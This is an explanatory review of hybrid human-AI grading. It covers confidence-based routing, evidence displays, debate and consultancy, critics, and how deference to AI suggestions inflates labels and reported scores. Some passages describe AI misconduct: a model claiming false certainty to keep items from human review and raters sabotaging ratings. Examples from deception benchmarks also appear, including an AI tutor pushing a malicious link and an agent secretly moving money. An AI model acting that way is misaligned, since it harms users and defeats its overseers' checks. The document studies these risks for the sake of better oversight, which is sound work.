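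They also looked at 122 test items on which the model was least confident within each source. The model was right on 37.7% of these and people on 35.2%. Sending all of them to people would have lowered the overall score slightly, to 68.6%. In the DeepMind experiment, people were almost 11 points better than the AI rater on the uncertain sentences. This explains most of the contrast between the two results, since sending low-confidence items to people helps only if people are better at them.

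The results vary a good deal by source:

| Source | People right | Model right | Only people right | Gain with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (web research) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 6.1% | 1.7 points |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 61.1% | 80.6% | 8.9% | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 6.9% | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 10.2% | 1.1 points |
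| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 0 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 83.3% | 81.7% | 11.7% | 0 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 73.3% | 81.7% | 11.7% | 0 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 21.9% | 0 |

Three of the four extra correct answers came from FACTS Search, the source most like the DeepMind task. On its 20 test items with the lowest confidence, people got nine right and the model got six. The fourth came from GPQA Diamond, where a mistake put the correct option first every time. People chose the first option more often there than on other sources, so that gain may not be real.

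People had more to contribute on the three deception sources, which supplied about a fifth of the test items but a third of those that only people got right. The model's confidence did not help identify those items. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating it, and on these sources none separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance.

Better calibration would not solve this. If a developer lowers an overconfident model's scores without changing their order, so that 0.9 becomes 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 sends people the same items that 0.9 did before. Calibration does matter when a rule compares the model's confidence with a person's, because 70% then has to mean the same for both. It also matters when one threshold covers several kinds of task. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling brought confidence closer to accuracy across all their datasets combined,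 but gaps of 14 to 18 points remained within individual datasets. A shared threshold can then send people too many items of one kind and too few of another.

A developer could instead route items by the type of question. Xu and colleagues read the disagreements and found that people did well on single-step web questions, such as naming the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced, while the model did better when the answer required several linked facts. In the Hidden Agenda transcripts, people noticed an assistant steering the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, and the model flagged suspicious links. These patterns are plausible, but the researchers found them after seeing who was right, and some are based on a handful of items.

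Shi and colleagues then gave a language model the patterns and had it route items by their content. This method found more of the items that people could correct than a rule based on agreement between repeated runs did, but it also replaced more of the AI's correct answers. On deception tasks, both methods missed many of the same corrections.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Repeated runs of a model can reveal uncertainty, but not a mistake it makes every time. Suppose a sentence gives 1859, the year digging began, as the year the Suez Canal opened, and an AI rater marks it "Accurate" on every run. The rater's confidence is 1, so the rule accepts the label, and a human grader who remembers that the canal opened in 1869 never sees the sentence.

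Confident errors were common even where hybridisation worked. The table of DeepMind results implies that the AI rater made 236 errors, 111 of them among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125, more than half, were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. Better human graders could not have corrected these, because the rule never sent those sentences to people.

A developer can look for such errors by also sending a random sample of the confident items to people. In the DeepMind data, the AI rater was right on 92% of the confident sentences and people were right on only 82%, so most disagreements would be the people's mistakes. Siding with people each time would make the labels worse. The developer would need experts to settle the disagreements, and could then estimate how often the AI rater is confidently wrong.

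Random checks also protect against a model that has a reason to mislead. If the rule relies on the model's stated confidence, the model can keep an item from human review by claiming to be certain. A random sample can still include that item, because selection doesn't depend on stated confidence. Jain and colleagues warn that future AI raters may be able to sabotage the rating process, and argue that developers shouldn't fully trust these raters without better ways for people to supervise them.

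### Newer models and better graders

The largest test so far, by Shi and colleagues in October 2026, gave similarly discouraging results. They tested rules that used a threshold, chose whichever of the person and the model was more confident, or predicted from both confidence scores whether each was right. The model's confidence came from its own statements or from the spread of its answers over five runs. They used Sonnet and Gemini on eight datasets, splitting six to fit the rules on some items and test them on others, and keeping two entirely for testing.

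Shi and colleagues compared 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and human-model pairing, half of them with people who had AI assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model, whichever did better. This comparison is demanding because a developer may not know in advance which will do better on a given dataset. But choosing perfectly between unassisted people and Sonnet on each item would have scored 78.0%, nearly 13 points above Sonnet alone, so the rules missed most of the possible gain.

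The researchers also tried to read confidence from inside a model, which most developers can't do with another company's system. They trained small classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen 3.5 9B, an openly available model, to predict whether its answers were right. They also fine-tuned the model to estimate its own chance of being right. Some of these methods helped on some datasets, but none consistently beat the better single source. Agreement among the three human raters, used as a measure of people's confidence, separated right from wrong answers less well (0.64, where 0.5 is chance) than Sonnet's stated confidence (0.73).

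None of this establishes whether the share of items that only people get right is shrinking. Shi and colleagues found a share of 12.7% with Sonnet and 13.2% with Gemini, compared with 8.9% for GPT-5-mini in the earlier experiment. But they included only datasets on which their screening model scored below 70%, which guaranteed many errors for people to correct. Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI was much better than ordinary people, and left out the source on which GPT-5-mini was almost always right.

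On a fixed set of questions, the share of items that people could correct must eventually shrink as the model improves, because it can't exceed the model's error rate. On the source where GPT-5-mini was right 98.3% of the time, even flawless graders could have added only 1.7 points. Developers can move on to harder questions, but people may not be able to answer those either. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model was wrong four times out of five, yet people could have corrected only 5.7% of the items. On SHADE-Arena, they could have corrected almost four times that share, though the model did far better there. People can apparently still add a good deal on tasks where they notice different things from the model, but on those tasks the model's confidence was no help in deciding when to ask them.

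By the third round of the DeepMind research, the human raters had practised, and their individual accuracy without AI help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The hybrid score rose to 90.3% with the same AI rater and threshold.

A threshold that worked last year may therefore be wrong after the model or graders change. To check it, a developer needs gold labels for the items the rule sends to people, and enough of them to compare the two accuracies. With only 30 such items, an estimate of a gap like DeepMind's 10.8 points could easily be off by 20 points in either direction.

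## What the grader is shown: verdicts, explanations, evidence and opposing arguments

When a rule sends an item to a person, the developer has to decide how much of the AI's work to show them. On the 280 low-confidence sentences in the DeepMind fact-checking task, the AI rater was right on only 60.5% and people working alone did better, so they had little reason to copy its verdicts. But the AI rater had also found quotations on the web, which a grader could use while ignoring its conclusion.

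### Ten groups of raters

To find out which parts of the AI's output help, Jain and colleagues split raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the output, and the others saw different selections from it. The search results section lists the AI's queries with the links and snippets they returned. The evidence is a short list of word-for-word quotations that the AI picked from those snippets. The reasoning splits the sentence into factual claims and explains whether each is true, citing the evidence. The output ends with the verdict and a confidence score. One group saw a simple debate between two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The researchers warned every assisted group that the AI could be wrong.

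| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence (two groups) | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Verdict | no clear change | better | no clear change |
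| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | worse (about 45%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84% | worse |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

"No clear change" means that chance could explain the difference from the unassisted group. The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.

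Evidence alone was the only display that helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but raters did worse than chance on the sentences it got wrong. The gain of about 15 points on the sentences the AI got right nearly offset the loss of about 16 points on the others.

If those two effects stayed the same size, the full display would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. The display would look much better on the sentences where the AI rater was confident, because the AI rater was right on 92% of those. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat evidence at higher confidence levels. But a developer who routes items by confidence can't use this advantage, because the AI rater alone is more accurate than assisted people on those sentences.

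Evidence may have been harmless because it was often sound even when the verdict was wrong. Suppose a sentence says that the Suez Canal opened in 1859. The AI quotes an encyclopedia that gives the correct year, 1869, but misreads it and marks the sentence "Accurate". A grader who sees only the quotation can catch the mistake, while one who also sees the verdict may defer to it. Jain and colleagues divided the sentences by whether the final verdict was right and did not check the quotations separately, so we can't tell from their result how graders would cope with misleading quotations.

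The overall six-point gain from evidence is also less certain than it looks. With nine comparisons against the unassisted group, the chance of at least one result this strong arising by luck is perhaps one in five. A caption in the paper also gives the unassisted group 69.3%, which would reduce the gain to four points, though the split figures are consistent with 67.3%, which gives six.

Raters took longer with every kind of assistance, and longest with search results alone, which did not improve their accuracy. The AI apparently saved them work by choosing a few relevant quotations, since the search results contained the same material.

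The researchers also offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus made no clear difference to overall accuracy in any of the three groups offered it. With the bonus, unassisted raters did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still deferred to wrong verdicts.

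### Raters with more practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the evidence display to take a majority vote on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majority in the first round. Using these votes for the 280 sentences and the AI rater's verdicts for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the votes came from unassisted people and 87.7% for the AI rater alone.

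Part of that two-point gain probably came from practice, since the unassisted votes dated from the first round, while the evidence experiment was open to everyone who had taken part since. In a new comparison with practised raters, unassisted individuals scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, and evidence no longer gave individuals a clear advantage.

| Practised raters' votes combined with the AI rater's verdicts | Overall accuracy |
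|---|---|
| Unassisted | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Perhaps practised raters had learned to find good evidence for themselves. Following the AI's verdicts could also lower their scores more. A practised rater who copied the AI on all 280 sentences would have scored almost 14 points lower than they did alone, compared with about 7 points lower for a new rater. Practised raters who saw the full output with its confidence score dropped from 74.1% to 70.0%. A display that works for new graders therefore needs testing again once they have experience.

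### Two candidate answers

A model can also offer two answers and leave the choice to the grader. Xu and colleagues tried this on the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model wrote its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and people saw both before answering. Another group received help through subtask delegation, described below. The table shows the accuracy of individual answers when GPT-5-mini's own answer was right and when it was wrong.

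| | Unassisted | Two candidate answers | Subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All 122 items | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

Seeing two candidates raised accuracy by almost ten points. Most of this came from items the model had got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. The 5.3-point gain on items it had got wrong could have been due to chance. People took up a suggestion only somewhat more often when the model was right (77%) than when it was wrong (61%). Their final accuracy was 38.3%, compared with the 37.7% they would have reached by copying the model's answer every time.

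The improvement is also much smaller when three people vote on each item, with majority-vote scores of 35.2% without the suggestions and 38.5% with them. The developer mostly needs answers that people get right and the model gets wrong. Majority voting produced 19 of these without suggestions and 17 with them, but their share of individual answers rose from about 12% to 15%, so it isn't clear whether the suggestions made people more useful for correcting the model.

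Xu and colleagues describe the pattern as over-reliance, but when the model was wrong, people with suggestions did no worse on average than people without suggestions. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, adding a verdict to the evidence and reasoning clearly did harm. Showing a second answer may have reminded people that the model was unsure, and the second answer was sometimes right.

Some people did worse with help, though. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence items, neither suggestion was right and the majority answered wrongly after having been right without help. Several of these items involved judging humour, such as New Yorker cartoon captions, or tedious logic that a patient person could have worked through. On 18 other items, people answered correctly even though neither suggestion was right.

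The suggestions helped most with long stories. A reader could look for a passage that confirmed a suggested answer instead of searching thousands of words for an answer. People also seemed to favour the first suggestion. When they passed over the right suggestion on puzzles and science questions, it was often the second one.

### Splitting a question into subtasks

In subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini splits a question into subtasks, answers each one, and gives each answer a confidence score. A person must answer any subtask that scores below 0.8 and can also correct the others. GPT-5-mini then combines all the answers into a final one. On average, it produced about nine subtasks per question and sent 20% of them to people.

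By majority vote, delegation got 36 of the 122 items right, while unassisted people got 43. This result contradicts Xu and colleagues' statement in their introduction that both kinds of assistance improved accuracy on these items.

Delegation worked best on web research questions that involve several separate facts, such as identifying a politician from two events in the same year. People could look up each fact the model was unsure of, and the combined answers were right on 11 of 20 items, compared with nine for unassisted people and six for the model. Delegation also raised the score on long stories from six to ten out of 16, the same score the model achieved alone. But people received only 0.5% of those subtasks and the model also wrote the final answer, so we can't infer much from the improvement about what people contributed.

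On graduate science questions, the score fell from six out of 12 to one. Many of these questions required weighing several technical constraints together, and solving the parts separately did not help. On some, the model answered every subtask with high confidence and sent none to people, but the final answer was wrong. In one kind of logic puzzle, the model translated each person's statement into symbols but left out the step of solving the puzzle.

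On the 17 items about deceptive AI behaviour, unassisted people got nine right and delegation got none. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this item into ten subtasks about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheets and payments. Neither list included a subtask on whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, which was the question people were supposed to answer.

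Getting 17 out of 17 yes-or-no questions wrong is far below chance, so the final answers probably didn't address the question. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious parts highlighted. Highlighting would keep the original question in front of the grader, though people might then defer to the model about which parts to read.

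### A good explanation for a wrong answer

An explanation is evidence for an answer only if the model would have struggled to write an equally good one for a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a grader finds its explanation convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, which raises the grader's confidence from 75% to only 77%. If the explanation makes the grader 95% sure, they trust the model more but are not much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

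Researchers had noticed this problem before the DeepMind experiment. The title of a 2023 fact-checking paper by Si and colleagues says that language models help people verify claims "except when they are convincingly wrong". According to Jain and colleagues' summary, showing people retrieved passages avoided over-reliance in that study. Showing explanations for and against a claim also reduced over-reliance, but made people more likely to reject correct answers. In a 2024 study of disinformation by Schmitt and colleagues, written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

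A model can also become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with consultants, which are models that argue to a judge for one assigned answer. Each consultant wrote several versions of its argument, and another model selected the most persuasive. With more versions to choose from, arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones, and the judge became less accurate. The judge was also a language model, so people might react differently. Khan and colleagues suspect that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

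In the example above, this would be like raising the 80% toward 90%. To lower that figure, the grader needs a way to test the explanation, or someone else with a reason to argue against it.

### Two models on opposite sides

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. If one debater claims that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and quotes a page that mentions that year, the other can point out that the page is about the start of digging. The judge can't defer to the model, because it is arguing for both answers, and has to look at the arguments instead. The researchers' central hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth.

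The early experiments used QuALITY's questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran two studies with human debaters, one with a single round of arguments and one with two. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had more success with strong human debaters, but not with GPT-4 debaters. They also introduced consultancy as a comparison. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing debater could have pointed it out.

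Khan and colleagues then succeeded with debates between language models in which the debaters could read the story but the judge could not. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote up to 150 words and could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. Consultants had twice as many words per round, so that judges saw about as much text as in a debate. The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept the 21 whose answers agreed best with the others' and who explained their decisions well. Each judge had 47 questions in the final test.

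| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The judges' confidence was also more informative after debates. They were right 94% of the time on the 65% of questions where they felt at least 75% sure. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. When judges were wrong after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. After a consultancy, it was usually because the judge had failed to get the decisive quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

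This result depended on the marked quotations. Without them, Khan and colleagues note, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge could not find out. The DeepMind evidence display also gave raters quotations that a program had matched to their source. A matching quotation can still mislead if it leaves out the next sentence, but in a debate the opponent can supply it.

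It is less clear that debate helps when the judge can see the same material as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with language models as judges. As in the earlier experiments, debate beat consultancy. When the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge, most judges also did better with debate than when answering alone, but they did better still when they read the article themselves. When there was no hidden article, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Reducing the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, which suggests that the later rebuttals added little.

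Human raters who could look things up have also gained little from reading both sides. In the DeepMind experiment, the debate group scored 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, though the difference from unassisted raters could be due to chance. The debate group didn't defer to the AI's wrong answers, but it didn't benefit from the right ones either. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained their model to argue both sides, and that raters had to read twice as much text as in the next-longest display. Some raters may have ignored it. In the chatbot experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where people could not use the web, reading an argument for each answer also did not raise their accuracy above the model's own.

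Comparing debate with double consultancy could also help separate the effect of rebuttals from the effect of hearing both sides. In double consultancy, the judge reads a separate case for each answer, and neither consultant responds to the other. Recchia and colleagues report that this was the strongest baseline in a 2024 study that trained models specifically to debate. If debate does no better than double consultancy, the judge gains from seeing both cases and the rebuttals add nothing.

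### Who chooses the consultant's answer

In these experiments, debate outperformed consultancy in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. ran each consultancy twice, once for each answer, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. In open consultancy, where the model picks its own side, the same judge would be right as often as the model. Kenton et al.'s model chose correctly on 88% of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with no hidden article, and 71% of questions with images.

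The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In this invented example, a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. After a debate, the same judge accepts 85% of the model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The last three columns give the judge's accuracy for three ways of choosing the answer. The same calculation works for any judge.

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Coin toss | Model right 71% of the time | Model right 88% of the time |
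|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| After consultancy | 90% | 50% | 70.0% | 78.4% | 85.2% |
| After debate | 85% | 30% | 77.5% | 80.7% | 83.2% |

When the model is right half the time, debate does best by a wide margin and deferring does worst. When the model is right 88% of the time, the order is reversed, even though the judge behaves the same way. Out of 1,000 answers, 120 are wrong, and the judge in the debate catches 84 of these but rejects 132 of the 880 right ones. To beat deference, a judge has to catch more wrong answers than they reject right answers, which gets harder as the model improves.

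In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after debates, far above the 50% they would have got by blindly trusting a consultant. A language model that could read the stories answered 92.5% correctly, though the questions may not have been exactly the same. Someone who only wanted the right answer might have done better to ask that model and believe it.

A developer may still prefer the debate, because it makes the judge's approval more informative. In the invented example, approval after a debate multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.85/0.30, or about 2.8, compared with 1.8 after a consultancy. The developer should therefore look separately at how often judges accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, instead of relying on overall accuracy.

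Assigning sides by coin toss gives researchers as many wrong answers to study as right ones, so they can measure both rates equally well. Kenton and colleagues also use it to represent a worst case in which human feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But Recchia and colleagues object that it can't test the worry that matters in practice, that people defer because they know the model is usually right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that a person using a chatbot is in a similar position to a judge in a consultancy. The chatbot, however, normally picks its own answer. Recchia and colleagues also mention a 2025 critique of assigned consultancy, which proposes to measure how strongly a method rewards truth-telling over deception.

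Assigned sides may also make the judge's job too easy. Kenton and colleagues found that judges rejected fewer wrong answers when the model had chosen them than when the researchers had assigned them. They suggest that a model makes its own mistakes mostly on hard questions, which the judge also finds hard. A model with an assigned side often has to defend a wrong answer to an easy question, and the judge can tell that the answer is wrong.

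In open consultancy, where the model chose its own answer, judges accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, so their approval gave no information about correctness. In open debate, where one model picks an answer and another has to oppose it, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected some right ones. On questions with a hidden article, open consultancy still produced higher overall accuracy than open debate, much as in the table's last column. The judges were language models, so the experiment needs repeating with people who know how reliable the model usually is.

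### Critiques

A critic is an assistant that looks for flaws in an answer without having to defend another one. It could mark a line of code and say what would go wrong there, or mark the year 1859 and quote a page that gives 1869. Like a debater's quotation, a critique gives the grader something to check, and it takes less time to read than two full arguments.

McAleese and colleagues (2024) built such a critic, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues, it did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. McAleese and colleagues also found that a critic that reports more problems catches more real ones but also makes more up. Graders who accept every criticism will then reject sound work, and those who learn to distrust the critic may dismiss a real bug.

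A developer can measure how much graders defer to an AI critic by planting invented criticisms among real ones and recording how often graders accept each kind. The test must also include flawed answers that the critic passed without comment, because graders who rely on the critic may stop looking for flaws themselves. Detecting this requires comparing their grades on those answers with the grades of people working without the critic.

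## How deference changes labels, agreement and reported scores

Developers usually combine labels into an accuracy figure, a majority vote among several graders, or a rate of agreement between graders. Deference changes all three, and it often makes the work look better than it is.

### Reviewing GPT-4's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 people recruited online, who made over 7,000 annotations. Most participants read quotes from small-group conversations held in New York in 2022 about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had listed 20 themes, such as family and friends as a reason to get vaccinated. Five people read each of the 200 quotes and ticked every theme that applied.

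The control group saw only the quote. Three other groups also saw the themes that GPT-4 had chosen for it. One group saw them in a line headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw the themes already highlighted on the form. The table shows how many of GPT-4's themes people also applied.

| People out of five who had to tick the theme | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
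|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. All five people agreed with GPT-4 most often when its choices were already highlighted. Suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 had a somewhat weaker effect, with 65% overlap at the lowest threshold.

The suggestions also changed how common some themes seemed among New Yorkers. Without them, the majority of annotators found only four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, the majority found 19. Wanting to get back to normal was four times as common as this theme without suggestions, but the two were equally common with the text suggestions.

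People who received suggestions were no faster than the control group, but they felt more confident in their answers. With GPT-4's suggestions, they averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds in the control group, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They passed basic comprehension checks about as often as the control group, but those checks used quotes on which nearly everyone agreed, so the checks could not reveal deference on harder quotes.

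This experiment can't distinguish people who abandoned their own judgment from people who hadn't formed one, because each person worked in only one group and nobody recorded an answer before seeing the suggestions. Someone who ticked the data theme after seeing it suggested may have overlooked it in the list of 20, had no opinion, or already decided that it didn't fit. Some of the increase could be an improvement, because a suggestion can remind people of a theme they overlooked.

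### A higher score for the same model

Researchers often use labels like these as the reference for scoring a model. The usual score is F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a theme that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's uses that the model found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

F1 = 2 × matches / (model's uses + reference's uses)

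Suppose a model applies a theme to 20 quotes and unaided people apply it to 10, with six quotes in common. F1 is 12/30, or 0.40. Another group labels the same data after seeing the model's choices, and applies the theme to 16 of the model's 20 quotes and two others. F1 is now 32/38, or 0.84, although the model's labels are the same.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara found a similar jump. GPT-4's average F1 score across the 20 themes was 0.47 against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The effect varied by theme. GPT-4's score on trust in community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82, while its score on life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81.

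Schroeder and colleagues point out that a team can easily, if unintentionally, test a model on labels it helped to write. This happens when people approve the model's labels and the team later treats the approved labels as human judgement. Taking the suggestions from a model other than the one being tested may not solve the problem. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (a score of 0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people, so labels that GPT-4 had influenced would probably raise Llama's score too.

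It is hard to say how much of the 0.79 is inflation, because the correct themes for a quote are partly a matter of opinion. The effect is easier to see when every question has a known answer.

### A plausible total with poor labels

Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 800 right. A grader is right 75% of the time, makes errors independently of the model, and marks an answer "Accurate" when it matches their own. The grader accepts 600 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones, so the developer reports an accuracy of 65%.

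Now suppose the grader defers on half of the questions, regardless of whether the model is right. They accept all 500 of those answers and 325 of the others. The developer reports 82.5%, which is much closer to the true 80%. But the grader now catches only 75 of the model's 200 errors (37.5%), down from 150 (75%).

The deferring grader's total is about right because the 125 wrong answers they accept nearly cancel out the 100 right answers they reject. Someone who marked a random 80% of the answers "Accurate" without reading them would get the total exactly right, but their labels would be useless for finding errors. A developer who checks only the total against a trusted figure can't tell these cases apart.

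The independent grader's 65% looks worse, but the developer can correct it. If *h* is the grader's accuracy and their errors are independent of the model's, then

model's true accuracy = (reported accuracy + *h* − 1) / (2*h* − 1)

With *h* at 0.75, the correction changes a reported 65% to 80%, but it changes the deferring grader's 82.5% to an impossible 115%. To correct that figure, the developer would also need to know how often the grader deferred.

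### Why more graders may not help

Developers often collect several labels for each item and use the majority label, because independent graders tend to outvote one another's mistakes. The table extends the example to five graders. In the middle column, each grader defers on their own random half of the questions. In the last column, all five defer on the same half, perhaps because those questions are the hardest.

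| | No deference | Each on a different half | All on the same half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader catches a model error | 75.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| One grader's labels are right | 75.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Two graders give the same label | 62.5% | 73.1% | 81.3% |
| Majority of five catches a model error | 89.6% | 27.5% | 44.8% |
| Majority's labels are right | 89.6% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| Model accuracy the majority reports (true figure 80%) | 73.8% | 93.2% | 86.9% |

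Without deference, a majority vote of five graders catches far more errors than one grader does. When the graders defer on different questions, the vote catches fewer errors than one grader does. Each grader has only a 37.5% chance of objecting to a wrong answer, so the majority accepts most wrong answers, and adding more graders would make this worse. In this example, a majority vote becomes worse than one grader at catching errors once each grader defers on more than a third of the questions, because each grader's chance of objecting to an error then falls below half.

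When all five graders defer on the same questions, half of the errors go unexamined, and the majority vote catches 89.6% of the rest. Adding graders helps only on the questions they judge themselves, so the total share of errors caught cannot exceed 50%.

Deference also makes the graders agree more. Two independent graders give the same label 62.5% of the time, and two who defer on the same half of the questions do so 81.3% of the time. Researchers often correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa still rises from 0.18 to 0.35 when the graders defer on the same questions, though it falls to 0.07 when they defer on different ones.

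Many research teams treat high agreement as a sign that labels are good enough. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, argue against this in educational research, where a kappa above 0.8 is often the threshold. Graders can agree perfectly because they share a misconception. If they all take "student engagement" to mean raising a hand, their labels will be consistent but will miss every student who is quietly paying attention. Thomas and colleagues recommend using disagreement to find unclear definitions and difficult cases. If all the graders have seen the same suggestions, much of that disagreement disappears, which makes these problems harder to find.

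Shared suggestions could also undermine tests of whether a model can replace human graders. Thomas and colleagues describe a test that compares a model with at least three people on 50 to 100 items to measure whether the model matches the group as well as an individual does. If those people had reviewed the model's labels, the model would have an unfair advantage.

### Experts with a list of topics

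Schroeder and colleagues say specialists might resist suggestions better than the people they recruited online. A small experiment in *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt this. Four experts in international policy analysed roughly hour-long interviews about AI policy in India.

The experts first decided which topics the interviews covered. Two of them worked alone, listed 14 and 21 topics, and merged their lists into one of 27. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics and ended with a joint list of 12. They mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their own.

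All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of them: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Most of these were uncommon in the interviews, but the experts firmly defended including policing and surveillance. If everyone had started from GPT-4's list, these topics might never have come up. Checking the labels later would not have revealed the missing topics, because graders can't assign a topic that isn't on the form.

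In the second stage, each expert assigned the agreed topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. The experts' average agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. GPT-4's apparent precision rose from 44% to 71% and its recall from 58% to 80%. Those averages correspond to a rise in F1 score from about 0.50 to 0.75, nearly as large as the rise among non-experts.

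Unlike the people in the New York experiment, these experts worked much faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words a minute compared with 96. The speedup varied widely. One expert went from 110 words a minute to 130, while another went from 87 to 330, which is faster than most people read. Choi and colleagues left the fourth expert out of the average because of interruptions.

With only four experts and four interviews in each stage, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, agreement with GPT-4 was higher when experts saw its suggestions, and this held for every expert and every interview. As in the New York experiment, nobody labelled the same interview before and after seeing the suggestions, so the result doesn't show how often experts changed their minds.

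### When suggestions make the labels better

A rise in agreement with the model can also mean that people are correcting their own mistakes. In the constructed example, deference raises the accuracy of one grader's labels from 75% to 77.5%, because the model is right more often than the grader. That helps a developer who only wants correct answers, but the grader catches half as many of the model's errors. With five graders, deference also makes the labels less accurate, because a majority of independent graders is right more often than the model.

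Labels made with a model's help can be very good. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) used language models to copy doctors' names, addresses and consultation hours from French medical directories printed from 1887 onwards. Two models processed each entry separately. If their outputs matched, the system accepted the result. If not, a person looked at the page and chose or corrected an answer. A second pair of models and a second person did the same, and a final reviewer settled the remaining differences.

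For the test, two people transcribed one page of about 380 fields without help from a model and then reconciled their versions. Measured against this transcription, the four models had word error rates between 4.4% and 14.1%, and the final labels had a rate of 0.3%. The second layer is meant to catch mistakes like those of one reviewer, who accidentally left a whole entry blank and introduced errors that the models had partly avoided.

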